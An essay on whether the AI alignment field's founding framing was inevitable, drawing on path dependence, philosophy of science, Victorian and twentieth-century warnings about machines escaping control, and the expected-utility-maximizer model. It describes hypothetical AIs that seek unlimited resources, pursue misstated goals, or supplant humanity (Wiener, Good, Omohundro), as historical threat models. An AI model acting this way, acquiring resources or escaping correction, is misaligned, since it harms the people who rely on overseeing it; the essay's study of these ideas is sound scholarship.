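# How much the framing of the AI alignment problem depended on who framed it first

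## Two questions about a field's history, and how to test them

The AI alignment problem is how to get an artificial intelligence system to pursue what people intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) treats the problem as a refinement of an old worry, already present in *Frankenstein* and in Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The research field is young, and a small group of people gave it most of its first vocabulary in the 2000s. They pictured a future AI as a maximizer of expected utility, an agent that scores every outcome and picks the action with the best average score. They also held that intelligence and goals are independent, expected a sudden jump to superintelligence, and prioritized the mathematics of ideal agents. These four ideas make up the field's founding framing.

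Two questions about this history are easy to confuse. Were people bound to start worrying about AI that escapes human control? And did that worry have to take the form it did?

An example from economics shows that such questions can have different answers. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagined an island where cars arrive all at about the same time and drivers have no preference for either side of the road. At first some keep left and some keep right. But a side becomes safer as more people use it, so once one side has a large enough lead, everybody else joins it. The island is almost certain to end up with a rule of the road, but nobody can predict which one, and something as small as a stray dog on the first morning might decide it. Similarly, concern about dangerous AI may have been almost certain to arise, while its founding framing depended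 on small events. Alternatively, the problem may have only one sensible description, which would make the framing as certain as the concern, or the concern itself may have depended on a few people.

In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and self-taught researcher, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to Burden et al., it first aimed to build a safe advanced AI and only later turned to the safety problems that such an AI would pose. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford in 2005. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) gathered the arguments of the period and brought them to a wide audience. Much of the discussion took place on LessWrong, a website that Yudkowsky started in 2009. Mainstream machine learning, the academic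 and industrial community that builds systems by training them on data or reward, was mostly outside this circle.

### Path dependence

Economists would call the island's history path dependent, meaning that early events, which could have gone otherwise, changed where it ended up. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) gives the standard example, the typewriter keyboard. Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, began with the keys in alphabetical order and rearranged them over several years because his machine's metal typebars jammed when a typist struck neighbouring ones in quick succession. The arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873. At the start of the 1880s there were perhaps 5,000 such machines in the United States, and competitors soon offered designs without typebars. One rival keyboard put DHIATENSOR in its home row, ten letters that are enough to spell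 over 70 percent of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was converging on QWERTY.

David's explanation has three parts. A typist's training has to match the machine's layout, so each is worth more when the other is common. The cost of using a system therefore falls as more people adopt it. Retraining typists was expensive while changing a machine's keys was cheap, so manufacturers adapted to the typists already trained, most of whom had learned on Remingtons.

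*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models this sort of story. Buyers arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. Half of them lean towards A and half towards B, and both technologies improve with each adoption. Suppose a buyer who leans towards B values it at 5 points more than A, and each earlier adopter adds 1 point to a technology's value. While A leads by fewer than five adopters, this buyer still chooses B. Once A leads by six, the buyer chooses A despite leaning towards B, and so does everyone afterwards. The lead rises and falls like a tally of coin tosses until it eventually crosses this threshold or the matching one for B. One technology is therefore certain to lock in, but no one can predict which at the start. Arthur also argued that the winner need not be the better technology, and that ordinary taxes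 and subsidies may fail to displace it.

Newcomers to a research field have similar incentives to adopt its existing terms. It is easier to publish, find colleagues and win grants with terms that reviewers and funders already know.

### Two urns

The Pólya urn, which David also uses, shows exactly how much one early event can matter in a simple case. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely.

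Red's share of the urn eventually settles, and it is equally likely to settle at any value between 0 and 1. After any number of draws, every possible count of reds is equally likely. After two draws, for example, the chance of two reds is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, the chance of two blues is the same, and the chance of one of each, in either order, is 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3.

Suppose the first draw is red. The urn then holds two reds and a blue, so red's share is 2/3. The next draw raises that share to 3/4 with probability 2/3 or lowers it to 1/2 with probability 1/3, which leaves the expected share at 2/3. The same is true of every later draw, so red's expected long-run share is 2/3.

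Before the first draw, red's long-run share, *x*, is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The chance of drawing red first is proportional to *x*, so after a red first draw the probability density at each value becomes 2*x*. The probability that *x* is below one half is then (1/2)² = 1/4, so red's chance of ending in the majority has risen from 1/2 to 3/4 after a single draw that was equally likely to go either way.

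Later draws affect the outcome far less. If the urn holds 50 red and 50 blue balls, one more red draw raises red's chance of a final majority from 50 percent to about 54 percent.

The effect disappears if we return each drawn ball along with one of the opposite colour. After a red first draw, the urn holds one red ball and two blues. The colour with more balls is drawn more often, and each time it is drawn we add a ball of the other colour, so red's share tends to one half whatever the first draw was.

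Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, uses the two urns to separate two claims. In both urns, the next draw depends on earlier draws, which Page calls outcome dependence. The Pólya urn is the only one whose long-run distribution also depends on earlier draws, a property Page calls equilibrium dependence. (Page would reserve "path dependence" for processes in which the order of events matters as well as their number, which excludes the Pólya urn. David's looser usage is the common one.) Page illustrates the distinction with the westward expansion of the United States. The regions that filled up in 1852 depended on where people had gone in the previous three years, but settlers would probably have reached California even without the gold strike.

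The distinction matters for the history of ideas. It is easy to show that a field's early papers influenced the ones that followed, but this outcome dependence leaves open where the field would have stood twenty years later if other people had written the early papers.

Self-reinforcement alone does not make the starting point decisive either. Page describes a biased urn in which drawing either colour adds more balls of that colour, but the batch added for brown keeps growing. Brown takes over whatever the starting mix. An idea with much better evidence behind it might win in the same way, however fashionable its rivals were at first. Page also cites a theorem that a process has a single long-run distribution, regardless of where it starts, if it has finitely many states, fixed rules for moving between them, and some route from every state to every other. A founder's influence can last forever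 only if one of those conditions fails. But Page adds that the process may take so long to reach equilibrium that the equilibrium has no predictive value, and this possibility is more relevant to a young field whose subject changes every few months.

### Lock-in or good choice?

Critics of this literature object that a thing may persist because it is good. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the first, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm, like the habit of parting one's hair on the left. In the second, people choose sensibly given what they know, but may regret the choice when they later discover that another option would have been better. In the third, a better option was feasible and somebody knew, or could have found out, that it was better. Only the third degree involves an avoidable mistake.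 Liebowitz and Margolis think such cases are rare, because someone has to know enough to choose correctly and yet fail to profit from the knowledge, while everyone else considers only the immediate payoff.

Liebowitz and Margolis's main example is the contest between two home video formats, Betamax and VHS. In their account, Betamax had the early lead, contrary to the popular story that an early lead let an inferior VHS win. Sony had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years before RCA began selling VHS machines in the summer of 1977, and VHS was ahead within months. The formats were technically close, but the VHS cassette was larger and held more tape, and buyers wanted to record whole films and football games.

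The QWERTY example is also disputed. David relied on US Navy experiments of the 1940s, which found that switching to August Dvorak's rival keyboard repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. The Library of Congress (2023) notes that Dvorak was a Navy commander and efficiency expert at the time, so the trial was hardly neutral, and that the federal government ran its own test in 1956 and kept QWERTY. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) reports that in the 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, consecutive letters fall on neighbouring typebars only 146 times with QWERTY but 2,358 times with Dvorak, about sixteen times as often. Each occurrence could jam the machine. QWERTY was close to the best design available for the typewriter of the 1870s.

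That result rules out the idea that the layout was an accident, but it does much less to explain why people still use it on keyboards with no typebars. A choice can be excellent at the time and survive for other reasons after the original ones have gone, so a historian has to ask separately why people made it and why it lasted.

How far the objection applies to research is uncertain. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that in a market, the owner of a better technology can subsidize its first users and recover the money later. Nobody owns a way of framing a research problem, so research lacks that remedy, though a researcher can earn a reputation by overturning a received view. The second degree is probably the most important to keep in mind, since a framing may have been the best available guess in 2003 and look wrong in 2026 without anybody having reasoned badly.

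### Contingent and inevitable results

Philosophers of science ask a similar question. In *How inevitable are the results of successful science?*, Ian Hacking asked whether, if a science's results are correct, any successful investigation of roughly the same subject would contain or imply them. Inevitabilists think it would, while contingentists think a comparably successful inquiry could have lacked them.

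Martin's *Is the Contingentist/Inevitabilist Debate a Matter of Degrees?* (2013) describes the debate's two extremes. Andrew Pickering, who wrote a history of particle physics, held that twentieth-century physics could have been no less successful without quarks. The physicist Sheldon Glashow held that intelligent aliens would arrive at physical laws equivalent to ours. Hacking objected that this assumes a lot about the aliens, who might never be interested in the structure of the proton. If the inevitabilist replies that a proper science must ask our questions with our instruments, then the thesis is only that identical investigations give identical results.

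Hacking's own position was that history and culture affect which questions researchers find worth asking, but once they have asked a question and answered it properly, the answer could hardly have been different. On this view, the founding framing of alignment is a likely place to look for contingency, since it consists largely of decisions about what to ask and how to picture the system. Hacking's condition of success is harder to apply to alignment, which is unsolved, than to physics, where an imaginary rival can be measured against a record of confirmed predictions. One can still make a more modest comparison of how well different framings fit the AI systems that people later built, and how much useful work came out of each.

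The French philosopher Léna Soler wanted stricter terms. Kinzel explains in *State of the field* that Soler thinks a contingency claim is controversial only if the alternative science is irreducibly different from ours, for example in positing entities that ours rules out. Soler expects the dispute to come down to whether the two sciences would converge in the long run. The requirement of irreducible difference is a useful check on stories about alignment. If one school speaks of a badly specified utility function and another of a badly chosen reward signal, and each can translate the other's findings, they have the same result in different vocabularies. The long-run standard suits alignment less well, because a field that needs answers before a certain technology arrives may not be able to absorb a twenty-year detour as physics can.

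Kinzel also shows that many contingency claims do not require the alternative to have been equally successful. The historian Peter Bowler argued that if Charles Darwin had not written *On the Origin of Species*, theories of evolution towards a predetermined goal would have dominated the late nineteenth century. This alternative biology was possible, but Bowler did not claim that it would have been as good as the actual one. A different alignment field might likewise have been worse.

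Hacking asked readers to rate themselves on a scale from 1, for a firm inevitabilist, to 5, and gave himself a 2. Martin thinks the scale is a mistake because people who disagree about contingency usually disagree about what is contingent and what it is contingent *upon*, which a single number can't express. He borrows the philosopher John Beatty's distinction between two senses of contingency. An outcome is contingent *per se* if history could have turned out differently from exactly the same starting point. It is contingent *upon* something if a different starting point would have led elsewhere, even if nothing random happened in between. The founding framing could be contingent in the second sense. The four ideas may have been almost certain given those founders, their reading and their interests, but unlikely with other founders.

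### The argument from multiple discovery

The best-known evidence for inevitability comes from discoveries that more than one person made independently. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection. The American sociologist Robert Merton argued in the early 1960s that this is normal in science, and that many discoveries credited to one person would have been made by others too if they had not dropped their work on hearing of the first result. If Merton was right, individuals matter less than their fame suggests, because someone else was usually close to the same discovery.

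Applying this argument to the history of a field raises two difficulties. First, independence comes in degrees. Darwin and Wallace had not copied each other, but both had read Thomas Malthus on population, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between people with nothing in common. Second, independent discovery shows that an idea was there to find, but not that a whole discipline would have organized itself around it. Merton and Bowler can therefore both be right. Wallace thought of natural selection without any help from the *Origin*, yet Bowler thinks that biology would have developed differently without that book.

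### Four tests

Kinzel doubts that historical cases can ever settle the general debate. An inevitabilist can always reply that a tradition that diverged would eventually have converged or was never really successful, and a contingentist can attribute any agreement to shared background. Evidence can still make it more or less likely that a single idea was inevitable, and four tests are practical enough to apply to each part of the founding framing.

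*Did others arrive at the idea independently?* Merton relied on this kind of evidence. It is strongest when the people had different training and different reasons for caring, and weak when they had all read the same few essays.

*Was a realistic alternative available at the time?* The claim that a problem could have been framed differently is interesting only if someone, with the information then available, proposed another framing that others could have adopted, since almost anything could have been different in the abstract. Such an alternative also distinguishes an avoidable error from a choice regretted only in hindsight.

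*Did the idea outlast the reasons given for it?* The QWERTY layout is still in use, although keyboards no longer have the typebars that were given as the reason for it. In biology, a founder effect occurs when a population carries a trait because its few first members happened to have it. A research field can carry an assumption in the same way, whether or not anything still justifies it. But a new and better reason may have replaced the old one, so this test requires looking at how people defend the idea now.

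*Did evidence dislodge the idea, and how quickly?* If researchers abandon an idea within a few years of good evidence against it, the founders affected how the field developed more than where it ended up, as in the urn that adds the opposite colour. If they keep it for decades, or reinterpret the evidence to fit it, the Pólya urn is the closer model. Even in that urn, the minority colour may become rare but never disappears. Crouch and Farrell (2002), in *Breaking the Path of Institutional Development?*, object to treating path dependence as fate, since the urn model itself leaves alternative paths available to people who see a need for change.

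## Was concern about dangerous AI bound to arise?

Between 1863 and 2000, at least seven well-known authors warned that machines might escape human control or take humanity's place. Their warnings may not all have been independent, because several of them had read or met one another, and the two earliest authors may not have meant what they wrote. They also disagreed about how the danger would arise. Some expected machines to displace people by evolving, one feared machines that carry out a badly stated purpose, and others wrote about machines that improve themselves.

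### Machines that evolve

*Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) traces the idea of evolving machines to the 1860s, within a few years of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859). The fear that something people create could threaten humanity is older. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), Victor Frankenstein stops work on a female companion for his creature because their descendants might endanger the human species. Darwin's theory suggested how ordinary machines could become such a threat without anyone intending it.

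Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer in New Zealand, read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after it appeared. In June 1863 he published a letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, in a Christchurch newspaper under the name Cellarius. He wrote that machines were developing far faster than plants or animals ever had, and that people were constantly giving them more power to regulate themselves. He argued that people keep and improve the most useful machines, and that this shapes machines as natural selection shapes animals. He predicted that humans would eventually become the inferior race. Butler expected the machines to treat people kindly, as people treat horses and dogs, because they would need human help to feed, repair and reproduce themselves. Even so, he called for the destruction of every machine, and said that if this was impossible, people were already enslaved.

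It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant this. Two years later he described machines as extra limbs that improve the people who use them, and in his novel *Erewhon* (1872) a character argues that machines are parasites on human greed. Some reviewers thought the novel mocked Darwin. In a letter to Darwin on 11 May 1872, Butler denied this and called the theory that machines would supplant humanity "obviously absurd". He said he had first developed the theory for fun and had put it in the novel to show how a little ingenuity can make an absurd proposition plausible. Butler admired Darwin and had reason to reassure him, so the letter doesn't settle the matter, but it does make his writing about machines weaker evidence of real alarm.

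Alfred Marshall, later a founder of neoclassical economics, started from a similar idea but was not alarmed. Around 1867 he read a paper called "Ye Machine", which was not published until 1994, to a discussion club in Cambridge. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on the period's ideas about self-reproducing machines, traces the paper to work on psychology, evolution and calculating machines. Marshall imagined a mechanical brain made of wheels. When two wheels turned together, a band connected them, and it tightened each time they did so again, until one movement set off the other. If such machines built copies of themselves with slight variations, those best able to find fuel would last longest, and natural selection would follow. Marshall thought selection might give them sympathy and moral character.

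The novelist George Eliot described a catastrophe in *Shadows of the Coming Race*, a chapter of her last book (1879). The narrator has watched a machine at the Bank of England weigh gold coins and reject the light ones. He imagines machines that supply, repair and reproduce themselves. Natural selection then drives out humanity, which has already degenerated because machines do its work. These machines have no consciousness, so the planet is full of intricate activity that nobody experiences. His friend Trost, whose name is German for "consolation", replies that machines are only extensions of the human body and would stop if people did.

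Butler complained that Eliot had "cribbed" *Erewhon*. The evidence is mixed. Eliot had read the *Origin* within days of its publication, knew Darwin personally, and lived with George Henry Lewes, who was writing about whether animals are machines, so she could have reached the idea alone. But her title refers to Edward Bulwer-Lytton's novel *The Coming Race* (1871), and when *Erewhon* first appeared, anonymously, many readers took it for Bulwer-Lytton's sequel, so she could easily have known it too.

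It is also unclear whether Eliot was afraid. When Trost asks whose premises these are, the narrator replies that they seem to be flying about in the air and that "Nobody really holds them." Small (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reads the chapter as a parody of contemporary talk about the future. Trost and the narrator both exaggerate, and neither reasons well. The narrator leaps from a machine that does one narrow task to machines that can do everything.

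Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, was more serious. In *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951), he told BBC radio listeners that a thinking machine might come to think better than people do. Even if people kept it subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, they would feel "greatly humbled" as a species. He thought that if the danger came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years, which he considered remote but close enough to cause anxiety. He expected people to write the machine's program, in a process resembling teaching, and did not rely on evolution. Still, he knew the earlier literature, and mentioned Butler in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, another radio talk from about 1951.

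The last of the seven returned to machines that reproduce. In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in the magazine *Wired*. He feared robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines because they might all copy themselves, and a single accident or attack could then spread without limit. He wanted people to give up research in the most dangerous areas. His worry began with a conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He also quoted George Dyson's history of machine intelligence, which takes its title from Butler's letter.

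### Machines that carry out the wrong purpose

Norbert Wiener, an American mathematician, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) warned about machines that do exactly what people tell them to do. If we cannot effectively interfere with a machine once it is running, he wrote, we need to be certain that the goal we gave it is the one "which we really desire".

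One of Wiener's examples was a machine that plans a war by learning to win a war game. If the game's definition of winning differs from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but sacrifices everything the country cares about, including its survival. Wiener compared this to the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because he cannot make it stop.

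Wiener's machine can be dangerous simply by acting too fast for people to correct it. Like the broom, it need not reproduce, improve itself or outwit anybody, which makes his warning quite different from Butler's or Turing's. Turing had observed in his BBC talk that people can give a machine orders without knowing what will follow, just as they can plant a seed without understanding germination. He took this as a reason to credit machines with originality, whereas Wiener saw it as a way for things to go wrong.

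Wiener and Turing had talked about cybernetics in 1947, but Wiener drew openly on stories about wishes that come true too literally, which are much older than computers. Someone who knew those stories and had programmed a computer could have made his argument without reading anything by Turing or Butler. His argument has lasted unusually well. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), a paper about how training data shapes neural networks, opens with Wiener's sentence as a statement of the alignment problem.

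### Machines that improve themselves

Science fiction writers imagined self-improving machines before digital computers existed. In S. Fowler Wright's story "Automata" (1929), machines learn to design their own offspring and take over. In John W. Campbell's "The Machine" (1935), the inhabitants of a distant planet build a thinking machine and set it to work on better versions of itself. The resulting machine looks after them so well that they lose their intelligence and worship it, and it finally leaves for their own good. Taylor and Dorin note that Wright and Campbell treated self-design as a way to accelerate machine evolution.

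Irving John Good, a British mathematician, gave the idea its best-known form in 1965. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could design an even better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought such a machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Apart from that warning, Good was keen to see the machine built, and he opened his paper by claiming that human survival depended on building it early.

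Good's paper originated in talks in October 1962 and January 1963, according to a note by him quoted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. He had been a statistician in Turing's codebreaking group during the Second World War, so the two men are not fully separate sources. Good's influence on Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and novelist, is clearer, since Vinge relied heavily on him, according to Burden et al. In 1993 Vinge argued that superhuman intelligence would bring a "singularity", beyond which nobody could predict events, and that humanity might become physically extinct if people could neither prevent nor confine it.

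### How many separate arrivals?

These seven authors did not all arrive at the concern independently. Turing knew Butler's work, Good knew Turing, Vinge built on Good, and Joy had encountered Butler's idea secondhand. Eliot may have read Butler's *Erewhon*.

A fairer test is to imagine the record without each author in turn. Without Butler, we would lose a reference in one of Turing's talks and perhaps some later fiction. E. M. Forster acknowledged Butler's influence on "The Machine Stops" (1909), a story about people who depend completely on a failing machine. But Turing made his case in the other talk without mentioning Butler. If Turing had never spoken about thinking machines, Good might not have written his paper, and Vinge would then have lacked his main source. Wiener's article and Campbell's stories would very probably still exist. Removing any one author would not remove the concern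 from the record, though in some cases one version of it would be missing for decades.

The differences between the warnings are evidence that they arose somewhat independently. People who adopt someone else's worry usually adopt the reasons for it too, as Vinge did. Butler worried because machines evolve under human selection, while Wiener worried because a stated goal can differ from the intended one. Neither argument depends on the other, so if both lead to the conclusion that people might lose control of their machines, there is more than one way to reach it.

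For the same reason, there is little evidence that the concern had to take the form it took after 2000. It kept returning with a different mechanism each time, and none of the seven authors described an agent that maximizes expected utility. Good's intelligence explosion came closest to the founding framing, but Wiener's warning doesn't depend on one, and Butler thought the change would take ages.

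### Voicing a worry, dating it and building a field

The claim that *somebody* would voice the worry has strong support, but it depends on background conditions. The Victorian writers lived in an industrial society, where people could watch machines make other machines, and many of these writers moved in the same London and Cambridge circles. Taylor and Dorin searched mostly in English and warn that young white men wrote most of the works they found, which may have biased the collection towards gloomy futures. In Beatty's terms, which Martin borrows, the worry was contingent upon an industrial society. This contingency is weak, because any society capable of building advanced AI would have to pass through a similar stage.

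We can be less sure that somebody would have voiced the concern by a given date. The mechanisms tended to appear in print soon after the ideas and inventions they depended on. In 1860, a year after the *Origin*, the American botanist Asa Gray compared the evolution of species to improvements in boats, and added that if boats could breed they would pass on their variations. Butler, Marshall and Eliot followed within two decades. Turing spoke three years after the first stored-program computer ran in Manchester, and Wiener and Good wrote within the next fourteen. So even without these people, some scientist would probably have published an earnest warning about thinking machines by about 1980. A more precise date would be guesswork, because Marshall's paper went unpublished for over a century and Campbell's self-improving machine appeared thirty years before Good's.

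The evidence that a *research field* would form is much weaker. Wiener's warning appeared in one of the world's most widely read scientific journals, and no field followed for forty years. One of the few direct responses came from Arthur Samuel, a pioneer of machine learning who had written the checkers program that Wiener used as an example of a learning machine. Samuel rejected the argument in *Science* in September 1960, replying that a machine has no will of its own and that nothing comes out of it that people have not put in.

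The warnings also pointed to different remedies, most of which give researchers nothing to study. Butler wanted to destroy the machines and Joy wanted to stop the research. Turing mentioned the power switch. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", the robots cannot reproduce without a secret formula that the humans keep in a safe. Taylor and Dorin found that Čapek was the only writer they studied who seriously considered how people might control machine reproduction. Most of the others thought the rise of intelligent machines was inevitable. A society that followed Butler or Joy might have produced a movement for prohibition and no alignment research. Wiener's warning turns most naturally into a technical question, because researchers can study how to state a purpose correctly and how to keep the ability to intervene.

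The field may have formed late because it needed determined founders, and none came forward until 2000. Or it may have needed AI systems capable enough to study, in which case it would have formed during the 2010s whoever was involved. Before the turn of the century the arguments were mostly speculation, as Burden et al. point out, and the astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge and Kurzweil at or beyond "the visionary fringe". The Singularity Institute opened in that climate, twelve years before the breakthrough in deep learning, so capable systems cannot explain why organized work began when it did. The early start probably did depend on a few people. It is harder to say whether the field would exist by now without them, and that depends partly on the safety work that AI researchers began independently from 1994.

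### Does the worry's age count against it?

Sceptics sometimes use this history to object that the fear cannot rest on an understanding of neural networks, since people in the 1870s could already describe machines replacing humanity and neural networks did not exist then. They argue that the fear must have another source, perhaps a general feeling that artificial minds are cold, alien and bad while living ones are good. On this view, modern technical arguments only add justification to a much older intuition.

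Butler provides the best evidence for this view. He told Darwin that he had built the argument to show how easy it is to be plausible. He argued by analogy. Much of Eliot's argument also relies on analogy, moving from a coin-weighing machine to a planet of unconscious mechanisms. If a satirist can make a convincing case for a conclusion he considers absurd, then a convincing case is weak evidence that its conclusion is true.

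But an argument can be older than a technology and still apply to it. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot derived a limit on the efficiency of heat engines from general principles. The limit also held for petrol and diesel engines, which nobody had yet built, because his reasoning did not depend on the details of steam. Wiener's argument is similarly general. It requires a gap between the stated purpose and the intended one, and a machine that people cannot correct in time. Anyone who doubts that it applies to a particular AI system has to show that one of these conditions fails.

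The worry has also outlasted Butler's reasons for it, because better ones replaced them. Butler had only the observed progress of machinery and an analogy with species. Turing could use a mathematical property of digital computers, which he called universality. Given a suitable program and enough storage and speed, a digital computer can imitate any machine whose behaviour can in principle be calculated. If the brain is such a machine, a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain. Turing guessed that this would take at least a hundred times the storage of the Manchester computer. He admitted that nobody knew how to write the program and that critics could reasonably dispute his assumptions. Still, this was a technical argument, unavailable in 1863, and it removed one of the main reasons for thinking that machines would always remain below people.

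The warning's age is also a poor guide to whether it is right, because the reassurances are just as old and an early date would discredit them too. Trost replied in 1879 that machines depend on us, and Turing's talk begins with Ada Lovelace's remark, made more than a century earlier, that Charles Babbage's planned computer could not originate anything.

The objection is much stronger against claims about probability. The general reasoning available to Butler or Wiener can show that losing control of machines is possible and worth investigating, but not that catastrophe is more likely than not. That depends on what kind of systems people build, how those systems generalize, and whether anyone notices trouble in time. Someone who was already nearly certain of disaster before any powerful trained systems existed can't have based that certainty on evidence about them, whereas an initially modest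 estimate that changed after studying such systems can reflect that evidence. The history of the worry doesn't settle whether it is justified, but it is a reason to ask anyone with a confident forecast when they formed it and what has changed it since.

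## The AI as a maximizer of expected utility

The founders of alignment research expected an advanced AI to maximize expected utility. Such an AI would measure everything it cares about on a single scale of utility, and it would have no reason to settle for less than the most it could reach. The early warnings about machines had not depended on any theory of how a machine makes decisions.

### The utility theorem

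In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a proof that anyone whose choices between gambles meet four conditions acts as if maximizing expected utility. A gamble, or lottery, gives each possible outcome a probability. Write L ≽ M if the agent likes lottery L at least as much as M, and L ≻ M if it likes L strictly more. The conditions, or axioms, are:

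- *Completeness*: the agent can compare any two lotteries, so L ≽ M or M ≽ L. If both hold, it is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- *Independence*: mixing two lotteries with the same third one leaves their order unchanged. If L ≻ M, then pL + (1 − p)N ≻ pM + (1 − p)N for every lottery N and every probability p above zero.
- *Continuity*: nothing is infinitely better or worse than anything else. If L ≻ M ≻ N, then some mixture of L and N is better than M, and some other mixture of them is worse.

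An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function *u* on outcomes such that L ≽ M exactly when Σ L(o)u(o) ≥ Σ M(o)u(o), where L(o) is the probability of outcome o under L. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, as with temperature scales.

For example, a traveller might prefer Rome to Brighton and Brighton to staying at home. We assign Rome a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0. By continuity, she likes some gamble between Rome and home exactly as much as a certain trip to Brighton. If that gamble gives her a 70 percent chance of Rome, Brighton's utility is 0.7. By independence, we can replace Brighton with this gamble in a coin toss between Brighton and home, which then gives her a 35 percent chance of Rome. The coin toss's expected utility is also 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. Every gamble reduces in this way to a chance of Rome equal to its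 expected utility, and she prefers the gamble with the larger chance.

The traveller need not calculate anything. The theorem concerns the pattern of her choices and leaves open what happens in her head.

### From exploitable agents to a forecast

The usual argument that an agent would satisfy the axioms is that one that violates them can lose something for nothing. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with an academic in 1955 who is choosing between three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). He prefers A to B and B to C, because each time he gains prestige for only slightly less pay. But he prefers C to A, because C pays much more. Starting from A, he pays the dean $20 to swap to C, $20 to swap to B, and $20 to swap back to A, which leaves him with his original contract and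 $60 less.

An academic who knew the whole sequence in advance would escape by stopping at C, because he would foresee that accepting the second swap leads to the third. Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers. The dean first offers to settle the matter at once if the academic pays a small fee to keep A. If he refuses, the dean offers B, and if he refuses that too, he can choose between C and A. Reasoning backwards, the academic knows that he would take C over A at the end, and so would take B over C before that. His first decision is therefore between B and A with the fee. He prefers A to B by more than the fee, so he pays for a contract he already had.

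In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro used this kind of argument to predict how AIs would behave. He argued that an AI able to modify itself would remove inconsistencies in its preferences because they wasted its resources. Self-improving AIs would therefore tend to become the rational agents of economic theory, even if their designers had built them differently.

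Yudkowsky's version did not depend on the AI rewriting itself. He argued that if people could see an AI wasting something it valued, a far more capable AI, or the process that had optimized it, would already have fixed the waste. Such an AI would therefore look to us like an expected-utility maximizer, whatever its internal design. One of his examples was a hospital trying to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. If it pays a million dollars to save one patient but refuses to pay ten thousand to save another, it could save more people with the same money. The hospital can avoid such waste only by acting as if a life had one consistent price.

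The argument's premises are that an agent that does not maximize expected utility can end up with less of something it wants and no more of anything else, and that an advanced AI would avoid this. The conclusion alarmed the people who drew it because a maximizer has no natural stopping point. Even an AI with a modest goal can nearly always raise its probability of success a little by acquiring more resources, and anything its utility function leaves out has no value to it.

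### An idea from the mainstream

This picture of an agent predates Omohundro and Yudkowsky. Economists had used it as their standard model of choice under risk since the 1950s, and AI researchers adopted it in the 1980s and 1990s to give programs a principled way to act under uncertainty. *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, first appeared in 1995 and became the field's standard textbook. It presents AI as the design of rational agents, which choose the action they expect to score best on a given performance measure. Its chapter on simple decisions lists the axioms of utility theory and defends transitivity with a money-pump argument.

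In 2000 the German computer scientist Marcus Hutter described an extreme version of the same idea, a mathematical agent called AIXI. It considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and gives each one a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so simple explanations count for more. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No real computer could run AIXI, because that would mean considering infinitely many programs, but AIXI gave researchers a precise definition of an ideally intelligent agent. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a system to increase a numerical reward, also has the form of expected utility maximization, with reward in place of utility. Hutter's doctoral student Shane Legg later co-founded DeepMind, one of the leading AI companies.

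A computer science student in the late 1990s would have found the maximizer in the assigned reading, so the idea was not peculiar to outsiders. If mainstream researchers had founded the alignment field in 2000, they might well have started from it too. But Hutter, Russell, Norvig and Yudkowsky did not arrive at it independently, since they all drew on the same theory from the 1940s, just as Darwin and Wallace had both read Malthus.

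Many economists used the axioms of expected utility theory as a standard of rational choice, and Russell and Norvig used them as a target for designers. The founders' own contribution came from Omohundro and Yudkowsky, who used the axioms to predict what any sufficiently capable AI would become, whatever its designers wanted. This use had much less support in the mainstream, and most of the later criticism concerns it.

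### Satisficers, tools and services

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI and later a winner of the Nobel prize in economics, had proposed an alternative in 1955. He argued that real decision-makers have too little information and computing power to maximize, so they instead set a level that would be good enough and take the first option that reaches it, which he called satisficing. Someone selling a house, for example, decides on an acceptable price and takes the first offer that meets it.

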